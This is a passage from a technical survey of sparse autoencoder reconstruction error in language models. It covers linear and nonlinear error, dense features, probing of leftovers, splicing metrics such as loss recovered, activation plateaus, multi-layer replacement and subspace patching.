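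Linear predictions of the leftover vector from the activation had an R² of 15% to 72%, which fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew. With PCA, R² would be 100%, because the leftover of a fixed linear projection is a linear function of the activation. An SAE that ignored certain directions on every token would also leave a predictable error, and Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so the linear map B might only have been correcting for their length. The predicted leftover would then point almost the same way as the activation, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5, which rules out this explanation.

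### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the leftover the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 and the regression explains half of the leftover's variance, each part accounts for 0.1 of the total variance.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, and only the linear error shrank. The same was true of individual tokens, and large SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there are fewer SAEs to compare. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated to still larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore also remain, and both parts would contribute to the error floor that Gao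 and colleagues found.

To explain this, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The leftover is then

e = missing features + dense component + mistakes on learned features

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the linear error, the part of the reconstruction error that can be predicted linearly from the activation, consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of the autoencoder's mistakes. This would explain why a larger dictionary reduced only the linear error.

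The researchers tested their estimates of the dense component and the SAE's mistakes on artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so every feature was known. They then hid some features from the SAE and added random noise at two points. Noise added to the activations represented the dense component and had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimate of that component. Noise added to the SAE's output represented its mistakes and had a correlation of 0.90 with the estimated mistakes.

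The method worked less well on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even when missing features were the only source of error, the regression could not predict all of it. In a simple example, three features lie in a plane, 120° apart, and their strengths vary independently and by the same amount. If an SAE reconstructs two of them perfectly and misses the third, the best linear prediction explains only two-thirds of the leftover's variance, because the learned features overlap with the missing one and a linear map cannot fully separate them. The other third counts as nonlinear error, although it comes from an ordinary missing feature.

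If models use superposition, some of the nonlinear error probably also comes from features missing from the dictionary. Missing features are unlikely to explain all of it, since their contribution should eventually shrink as the dictionary grows.

The two kinds of error differ slightly. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of one leftover from Gemma 2 9B, where the parts were about equal in size. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error, and the features learned from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Even the SAE trained on the linear error left more than half of that error's variance unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the linear error is mostly ordinary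 sparse features that a larger dictionary would capture.

Finally, they spliced in the reconstruction with one part of the leftover added back. Each part reduced the damage to the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither is noise with no effect on the model.

### Partial remedies

If the nonlinear error comes from mistakes, a better encoder might reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds one direction at a time and readjusts the weights. With the same number of active features, the total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Any mistakes behind it must come mostly from the dictionary itself, from the limit on active features, or from errors that gradient pursuit also makes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a theoretical reason to expect a faulty dictionary, finding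 that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse.

Outputs from SAEs on earlier parts of the model also predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 6–10% of the whole leftover. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is inflated because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting that reconstruction.

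Engels and colleagues also suggest adding a small dense path beside the sparse dictionary. This would help if the SAE poorly reconstructs a few directions that carry information on nearly every token.

### Structure present on most tokens

Many SAEs learn some features that are active on a large share of tokens. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features are part of the reconstruction, but they count toward the limited number of active features. Any dense signal that does not fit within that limit ends up in the leftover.

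Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an artefact of training by removing the subspace those features span at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the residual stream.

These features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. This is inefficient because the quantity takes up two dictionary directions and one active feature on nearly every token.

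Some dense features have a clear role. In early layers, they track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the". In the last layer, some promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair of dense features reconstructs most of the first principal component.

Other directions seem to change meaning from one text to another. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along eleven such pairs and had another language model judge which side of the pair each continuation matched. The judge called 2–5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If these directions do change meaning between texts, a dictionary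 that gives each direction one fixed label will misdescribe them even if it reconstructs them perfectly.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with a penalty that grows with the square of how often a feature fires. In SAEs with 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' result, because an SAE can spread a dense signal over many rarer features or leave it out.

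In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues gave SAEs a dense path like the one Engels and colleagues had suggested. The path runs in parallel with the sparse dictionary and passes the activation through 24 linear coordinates, about 1% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. At layer 12, this reduced the number of dense features by up to 84%. Delisle and Tan's bypass does something similar for the first principal component alone.

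At the same sparsity, the dense path also improved scores on two benchmarks, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing measures how well a few features can detect a given concept. The improvement on targeted probe perturbation is weak evidence, because Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that this benchmark fails several reliability checks and recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs.

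Removing the component captured by the dense path multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components multiplied it by only 2.8, although Deng and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as geometrically almost identical. Small geometric differences can therefore have a large effect on loss, as the uneven sensitivities in the KL formula would suggest.

However, the increase is so large that it is hard to interpret. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would give a loss of about 12.5. The damaged model did worse than that unless its original loss was below 1.7, which would be low for ordinary text. A model that only lacked information could still do better than equal probabilities by favoring common words, so the removal probably also pushed activations into a range that the later layers could not handle.

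Deng and colleagues compared this dense component with the features in an SAE's sparse dictionary. Removing the 787 sparse features most aligned with the component multiplied the loss by 2.9, so the SAE had apparently spread the component over many more features. Removing 2,048 features associated with the topics of exam questions barely changed topic classification, while removing the dense component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance. If the classifier was not retrained after the removal, it may have failed only because its inputs had shifted, and the other directions could still hold usable topic information.

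### Probing the reconstruction and the leftover

Linear probes can show what kind of information a reconstruction loses. Smith and colleagues trained them to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They measured the probability that a probe scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes on the original activations reached 1.0 on prompts like those in training and above 0.999 on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

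Probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. Further training the SAE on chat data reduced the gap on new prompts to 0.039. The reconstruction evidently kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some of what carries over to new ones. The lost information must be in the leftover, though a probe may need the reconstruction as well to use it. Smith and colleagues do not report a probe on the leftover alone.

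The problem may be worse for unusual text in general, because *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors. A test on only familiar text could miss the cases where the SAE loses the most.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of probes on SAE features with standard methods. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they varied the amount of data, class balance, label noise and the difference between training and test data. SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression in all four settings, though they did better on some datasets. Adding SAE features to a set of standard methods did not consistently help either. These probes use the feature activations, so their poor results could mean that the SAE lost information or only that it stored it in an inconvenient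 form. Probes on the reconstructions and leftovers would help distinguish these explanations. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

A probe can succeed on the leftover even when the reconstruction contains the same information. If an SAE underestimates a feature's strength by 10%, a tenth of that feature remains in the leftover, and a probe can multiply it by ten. Comparing probe results on the leftover and the reconstruction is therefore more useful than probing the leftover alone.

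*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* makes this comparison for a privacy task: detecting from a model's activations whether a given document was in its fine-tuning data. In experiments on Pythia models, detectors did worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, but recovered much of the lost signal from the leftover. Detectors did better on the leftover than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six model families. Differences in activation length, document length and word counts did not explain the pattern.

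The result makes sense if training on a document leaves only a faint trace in the activations, because using an SAE feature to represent that trace would hardly reduce the squared error. Deleting every suspicious feature could then leave the evidence of training data intact.

It is less clear that the sparse dictionary causes the effect, because any method that removes the largest sources of variance might make a faint signal easier to detect in what remains. Training the same detectors on the leftover from PCA, with the number of components chosen to match the SAE's FVU, would show how much of the effect is specific to SAEs.

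### Removing leftovers from a circuit

Probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A study of subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B provides more direct evidence of use. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model has to predict a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go". The researchers treated the model as a network of SAE features plus one leftover, or error node, for each place where an SAE reconstructs an activation. This let them replace some nodes with their averages over the dataset and measure how well the remaining nodes, the circuit, performed.

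They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, and "empty" means that every node has its average value. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Prompts on which the full model was unsure made the denominator tiny and the scores erratic, so they kept only the third or so of prompts on which it was confident. This reduced the average faithfulness of a circuit with about a thousand nodes from 0.83 to 0.53, a reminder that averages of such ratios can be misleading.

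Replacing the residual-stream leftovers at the last token in all but the last two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Leftovers from attention and MLP outputs mattered much less. No single layer seemed to be responsible. Replacing the leftovers in a few neighbouring early layers had only a mild effect, but replacing them throughout layers 11–18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

The researchers then restored some later SAE features to their original values while keeping the leftovers at their averages. Restoring 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to about 0.8. Much of the damage therefore came from the model failing to compute those later features, including one for plural subjects. The researchers suspected that the leftovers held intermediate steps of a computation spread across several layers, but missing features at the earlier layers would explain the result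 equally well.

It's also possible that the leftover carries nothing specific to the sentence. An SAE reconstruction is an unusual input for the later layers, and adding the leftover turns it back into a normal one. Without it, the later features might fail only because the activations are unlike any the model saw in training. This explanation would be especially plausible if the nonlinear error accounted for most of the effect.

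One result counts against it. Using the leftover from a matching sentence with the other verb form moved the model's preference towards that form, so the leftover must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. But that difference could still be a faint copy of a plural feature that the SAE had already learned and slightly underestimated, and the leftover could also serve both purposes.

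### Telling the explanations apart

Swapping leftovers between sentences would be a cleaner test than averaging them. Averaging cancels whatever varies from sentence to sentence, so it can make an activation unusual even if the lost details were irrelevant. A leftover from another sentence is at least typical. If leftovers matter only because they keep activations in a familiar range, then in a sentence with a plural subject, a leftover from a singular-subject sentence should work almost as well as one from another plural-subject sentence. If the leftover carries the subject's number, only the one from the plural-subject sentence should help.

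To rule out faint copies of learned features, one could use regression to remove the part of the leftover that is linearly predictable from the reconstruction. If swapping what remains still changes the verb, the leftover contains something that a linear correction to the reconstruction could not supply.

Adding back the linear and nonlinear errors separately would also help show what the leftover contains. If the linear error alone restored agreement, the likely reason would be missing features or dense structure. If only the nonlinear error restored it, the cause could be either the SAE's mistakes or, because of superposition, missing features that overlap with learned ones.

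To distinguish missing features from dense structure, one could retrain the SAE with a larger dictionary or with a small dense path, then replace the leftovers with their averages again. The larger dictionary should capture missing features, and the dense path should capture dense structure. The dense path needs the same kind of random-direction control as the bypass.

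## Running the model on the projection

The reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer, usually at every token position. Later layers receive information about the text only through the residual stream, so they lose all access to whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

### Added loss and KL divergence

The simplest measure of the damage is the added loss. Delisle and Tan spliced SAE reconstructions into nine models and found added losses between 0.08 and 0.24 nats (units of loss computed with natural logarithms). An added loss of c nats multiplies the probability of the actual next token by e^(−c) on geometric average. That token is therefore about 9% less probable in Llama-3.1-8B, where the added loss was 0.089 nats, and 21% less probable in Pythia-6.9B, where it was 0.238 nats.

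The added loss doesn't closely follow the reconstruction score. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B leaves 25% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained and GPT-2's leaves 14%, but they add almost the same loss (0.089 and 0.081).

Added loss and KL divergence would be equal on average if the text had been sampled from the model, but they can differ on real text. In the earlier example, splicing changed the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, for a KL of 0.09. If the first candidate comes next 80% of the time, the added loss is also 0.09. If it comes next only 60% of the time, splicing lowers the loss by 0.10, because the error happens to correct an overconfident prediction. KL is therefore the better measure of fidelity to the model, including its mistakes.

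### Loss recovered

Neither number has an obvious scale, so researchers often report the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

In Delisle and Tan's test, Llama-3.1-8B had a loss of 2.725, which splicing raised to 2.814. Suppose that zeroing the stream makes the model give its roughly 128,000 tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 128,000 ≈ 11.76. Then

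loss recovered = (11.76 − 2.814) / (11.76 − 2.725) = 99.0%

A much worse reconstruction that added a full nat, making the right token 63% less probable, would still score 89%.

The score is inflated because the baseline is an ablated model that makes the same prediction whatever the text, and almost any reconstruction will do better than that. If every position holds the same vector at some layer, attention averages identical values, so every later layer gives the same output at every position.

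*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with its mean instead of zeros, on the grounds that zeros are an abnormal input and inflate the damage. This helps somewhat. If the ablated loss fell to 7.5, the two reconstructions above would score 98% and 79%. But a single mean vector carries no more information about the text than zeros do. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses zero ablation, both for loss recovered and for a similar score based on KL divergence.

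Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. Their largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But with its reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If zero ablation raised the loss by about 9 nats, as in the Llama example, the missing 1.8% is about 0.16 nats. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute.

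Compute equivalence is a more informative scale, but it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models, and outsiders often lack this information. It also compares only average loss. A spliced GPT-4 and a smaller model with the same loss would probably make different mistakes.

Scores with similar names can have different denominators. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, divides the added loss by the original loss, so a score of 0 means the loss has doubled. By that definition, the Llama reconstruction scores 96.7% instead of 99.0%.

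In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an SAE with eight active features explained 96.1% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, but splicing its reconstruction into the model raised the loss by 76.5%. Most of the explained variance probably comes from the dominant first component again. The participation ratio logged for this layer (the squared sum of the component variances divided by the sum of their squares) is 1.18, which is only possible if one component holds about 92% of the variance. If nearly all the error lies outside that component, the SAE misses about half of the remaining variance.

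The SAEs in the log were also trained on only 10 million tokens each. In the smaller Pythia-70M, training for 50 million tokens halved the rise in loss from splicing, from 66% to 33%, while the explained variance rose only from 81% to 86%. So the 76.5% is weak evidence of how well SAEs can do at that layer, though it's a good example of how little can be learned from the variance score.

### SAE errors against random errors

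In 2024 Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's output considerably more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the activation. On two million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstruction, depending on the layer, so the effect of an error depends on more than its size. The gap remained when Gurnee altered a single position, so errors building up across the text could not explain it. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

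This result was hard to interpret. SAEs may have systematically dropped information the model needed. But a perturbation in a uniformly random direction is also very mild, because it spreads over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's stream, and the KL approximation implies that most of them hardly affect the next token.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer baseline. Earlier work had moved the activation towards another activation, drawn either from real text or from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. That direction is x_target − x, so following it also subtracts the original activation, which seems to cause much of the effect. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features, and it varies in the same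 directions as real activations.

Most of the excess disappeared against this baseline. At layer 6, the reconstruction errors and the new random errors had nearly the same KL across SAEs of varying sparsity. They matched less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say the differences between layers remain unexplained.

An SAE's error changes the model's predictions about as much as a change of the same size drawn from the ordinary variation between texts, which is a reason for caution about SAEs. A good simplification would change the predictions less, because it would leave out mainly what the model doesn't use.

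Lee and Heimersheim also added single SAE features to activations where those features were inactive. Features from every SAE had more effect than uniformly random directions. How they compared with the matched baseline depended on the SAE, and features from sparser SAEs had more effect.

### Activation plateaus

When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors step by step, the KL stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier called such flat regions activation plateaus. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect the later layers, but the effect grows sharply beyond a certain distance.

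In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether combinations of SAE features behave like real activations. They built two kinds of synthetic activation from a real one. The simpler kind replaced each active feature with another that fires about equally often, but kept the original activation strengths. The structured kind also matched the cosine similarities between the strongest feature and the others.

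One experiment took a real activation from an early layer, moved it towards various targets in steps of equal length, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest.

| Target | Mean step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| Structured synthetic | 43.5 |
| Simple synthetic | 49.6 |
| Random, same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The structured activations came close to real ones on this test. But when Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation and moved towards a random one, both synthetic kinds had less distinct plateaus than real activations. The SAE's own reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Plausible feature strengths are therefore not enough to make a normal activation, because the combination of features also matters. This is a bigger problem for editing features than for splicing in a reconstruction,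 which keeps the combination that the SAE found in a real activation.

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. A model that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) derive a testable prediction from this idea, that a push along one feature should move the activation off the plateau sooner than an equally strong push spread over two features.

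They rotated activations towards chosen directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured the angle at which the effect near the end of the network crossed a threshold. Measure pushes along two directions in units that make each one alone break the plateau at 1. A mixture with amounts u and v then breaks it when

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p = 2, only the overall length of the push matters in these units. If p is larger, mixtures have to be longer. In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions (differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home") and 2.28 for the most active SAE features. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for principal components, random directions and differences between unrelated activations. Contrastive directions also gave p above 2 in five other models.

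With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a push along one to have the same effect. If the same rule held for a hundred directions, an equal mixture would have to be 35% longer. An SAE error concentrated in one missing feature could therefore do more damage than an equally long error spread thinly over many. The quadratic KL approximation (p = 2) doesn't capture this difference.

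The true effect may be stronger, since p fell towards 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions away from the candidate features. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. But a p above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus could come from general robustness, or from later layers moving unusual activations back towards normal ones, without any correction of individual features.

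### Whether high-variance directions matter more

It's tempting to conclude from all this that variance has nothing to do with importance. That goes too far. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how the MLPs in Qwen3-8B treat pushes along about a thousand directions at each of several layers. For a direction d of length one, they added a small push to the MLP's input and calculated the gain:

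gain = (change in the MLP's output along d) / (size of the push)

The MLP adds its output to the stream, so a gain of −0.3 removes 30% of the push. Between layers 6 and 30, gain rose with the variance of the activations along the direction. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.88, except at layer 18, where it was 0.59.

At layer 10, the gain was about −0.08 for the leading principal components, −0.19 for concept directions and −0.34 for random directions. Ignoring attention, five successive MLPs with these gains would leave 66% of a perturbation along a leading component and 13% of one along a random direction. This difference helps explain why uniformly random errors do so little damage, although Gurnee's result came from a different model. It also gives explained variance some causal relevance, because errors in high-variance directions tend to persist longer.

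A negative gain means the MLP cancels part of the push, so a gain of −0.34 is a stronger response than −0.08. The measurement also excludes any change in the MLP's output at right angles to d, so it could miss a low-variance direction that fades from the stream after having an important effect elsewhere.

Concept directions had almost exactly the same gain as principal components with similar variance, within 0.004 in the middle layers. So a single MLP doesn't seem to protect directions just because they represent concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a difference between concept directions and principal components, but they measured mixtures of directions over nearly the whole network, and the difference may arise only in that setting.

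*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Scrambling a flat, low-variance part of the stream by rotating it changed the model's behaviour at once, and far more than shrinking the same part did. The two findings are compatible if the model dampens each low-variance direction somewhat but relies on many of them together. A projection that drops hundreds of them could then do serious damage, even if dropping any one would be harmless.

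### Replacing several layers at once

A complete account of a model would have to cover many layers, but reconstructions that are good at single layers may not be good when used together. Once the first SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, the next SAE receives an activation that the original model never produced, and its errors may grow.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to reduce this problem. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map with an offset that predicts each chosen layer's activation from the previous one's. The SAE at the later layer then learns only what the map fails to predict. To rebuild the full activation, they apply the map to the previous reconstruction and add the SAE's output:

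x̂_later = A x̂_earlier + c + SAE output

With four layers of Pythia-1.4B replaced, these residualised SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%) but gave a lower loss when every SAE received activations from the intact model. With 320 active features per layer, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs were better with very few active features and residualised ones were better with 160 or 320.

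The comparison with intact activations is not quite even. Each replacement overwrites the whole stream, so with ordinary SAEs the final loss depends only on the last of the four SAEs and its active features. A residualised reconstruction at the last layer also uses the features from the three earlier layers. These additional features may account for some of the residualised SAEs' advantage. Giving the last ordinary SAE four times as many active features would be a useful control.

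Poduval and colleagues also measure overinteraction, which is the loss added by replacing all the layers together minus the sum of the losses added by replacing each one alone. If two layers each add 0.2 nats alone and 0.3 together, the overinteraction is −0.1 nats. Ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially with few active features. A likely reason is that dictionaries at different layers drop much of the same information, so summing the single-layer losses counts its effect more than once. With 80 or more active features, residualised SAEs had values much closer to zero, so the sum of the single-layer losses predicted the joint loss better.

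In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, but did not rebuild the residual stream itself. Each of the transcoder's sparse features reads the stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. The largest version matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

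To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the leftover back at each MLP as a fixed error node, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values. The resulting model's outputs match the original's exactly, but this doesn't show that the reconstruction is good. Adding back the leftover restores the original activation for any dictionary, even one made of random directions.

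The replacement score is the share of the total influence from input tokens to output that passes through features rather than error nodes, so a better dictionary has a higher score. The analysis also has a gap because the attention patterns are frozen. It traces what attention moves between positions but not why.

### The same output by a different route

One can also train an SAE directly on the splicing test. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction error in the training loss with the KL divergence after splicing, alongside a sparsity penalty. A second version also penalised errors in the activations at later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in.

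| Training objective | Active features | Features in use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained on the model's output need fewer than half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to reach the same loss. Many of the features in ordinary SAEs must therefore represent things that matter little for the predictions.

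However, the SAE trained only on output KL reconstructed the activations much worse at layer 6 and every later layer. The spliced model made predictions similar to the original model's through different intermediate states, possibly by a different computation. Penalising errors at later layers largely fixed this while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. Lee and Heimersheim also found that features trained end to end did not affect the output more strongly than ordinary ones. At a similar sparsity, the features trained only on output KL had the weakest effect.

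Even matching every later activation would not show that the model uses the SAE's features, because later layers receive only the reconstructed vector, not the coordinates that produced it. In the small dictionary from earlier, (6, 6, 8) is both 6a + 10c and 9b + 5d. Splicing in either version produces identical later activations and predictions, so splicing scores can't be used to determine which pair of directions the model computes with, if it uses either.

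A good score also doesn't show that the model ignores what the reconstruction leaves out. If the stream holds the same fact in two places and the reconstruction keeps only one copy, the model's predictions may not change, even though later layers normally use both. Ameisen and colleagues accept that matching outputs doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms, and they check their graphs by perturbing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with those predictions, with some deviations.

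### Unfamiliar text

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that a simplified model can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They simplified the key and query vectors, which determine where an attention head attends, rather than the residual stream, but the same risk applies to any projection fitted to data.

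Friedman and colleagues first studied small transformers trained to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and either projected them onto their leading directions or replaced each with the nearest cluster centre. On familiar bracket patterns, four dimensions were enough to give nearly the same predictions as the original model. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

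A simplified model can also be unfaithful by outperforming the original. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, a rule that requires no fitting to data. The simplified model matched the original on everything except nesting deeper than in training, where it did slightly better.

They then trained larger models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often in the new languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The head seems to copy earlier text, which requires telling apart many specific words. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so not all unfamiliar data lowers agreement.

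A likely explanation is that the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which often suffice for familiar examples. Finer features can vary little in the fitting data but be essential on harder cases. Adding harder cases to the fitting data should help if these features are missing from it, but may not if they are present but weak.

Splicing tests on SAEs have the same limitation. Low added loss on web text is good evidence that the reconstruction is sufficient for predicting web text, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where Smith and colleagues' probes on reconstructions lost far more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

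## Changing activations inside a chosen subspace

To test whether a model uses a particular set of coordinates, which splicing can't show, researchers change the coordinates and see whether the answer changes as predicted. In subspace patching, they run the model on two inputs, a base and a source. They replace the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the source activation, leave the part at right angles to the subspace (the complement) unchanged, and finish the run.

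If the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

If the base activation is (6, 3, 2) and the source activation is (0, 3, 5), patching along the third axis gives (6, 3, 5).

### Searching for the subspace

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows, such as column-by-column addition with a carry. With 12 + 34 as the base and 18 + 35 as the source, giving the base the source's carry should change the tens digit of its answer from 4 to 5. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation, so that replacing the base's first k rotated coordinates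 with the source's produces the answer the algorithm predicts as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base-source pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

The analyst has to choose k. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation, but the learned subspace can be large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, and the learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions in two versions of a model. A random subspace of that size would contain about half of the squared difference between two activations, so the result hardly narrows down where the carry is.

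A perfect score does not show what the subspace stores. In the original DAS experiments, one subspace perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but closer inspection showed that it could be split into parts that represented the identities of the two words.

### A direction the network never uses

A patch can also succeed along a direction that plays no part in the normal computation, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network. It turns a number x into three hidden values and then back into x:

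x → (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden value is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero on real inputs. Only the third carries the number from the input to the output.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore

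(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if v carried the input. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. The patch along v works because it turns the variation in h₁ into a push along h₂, which no real input ever produces.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the choice of axes in such a small network. v plays the role of h₃ in a suitably rotated basis. They argue that real transformers are different because a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream.

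### Name order and facts in GPT-2

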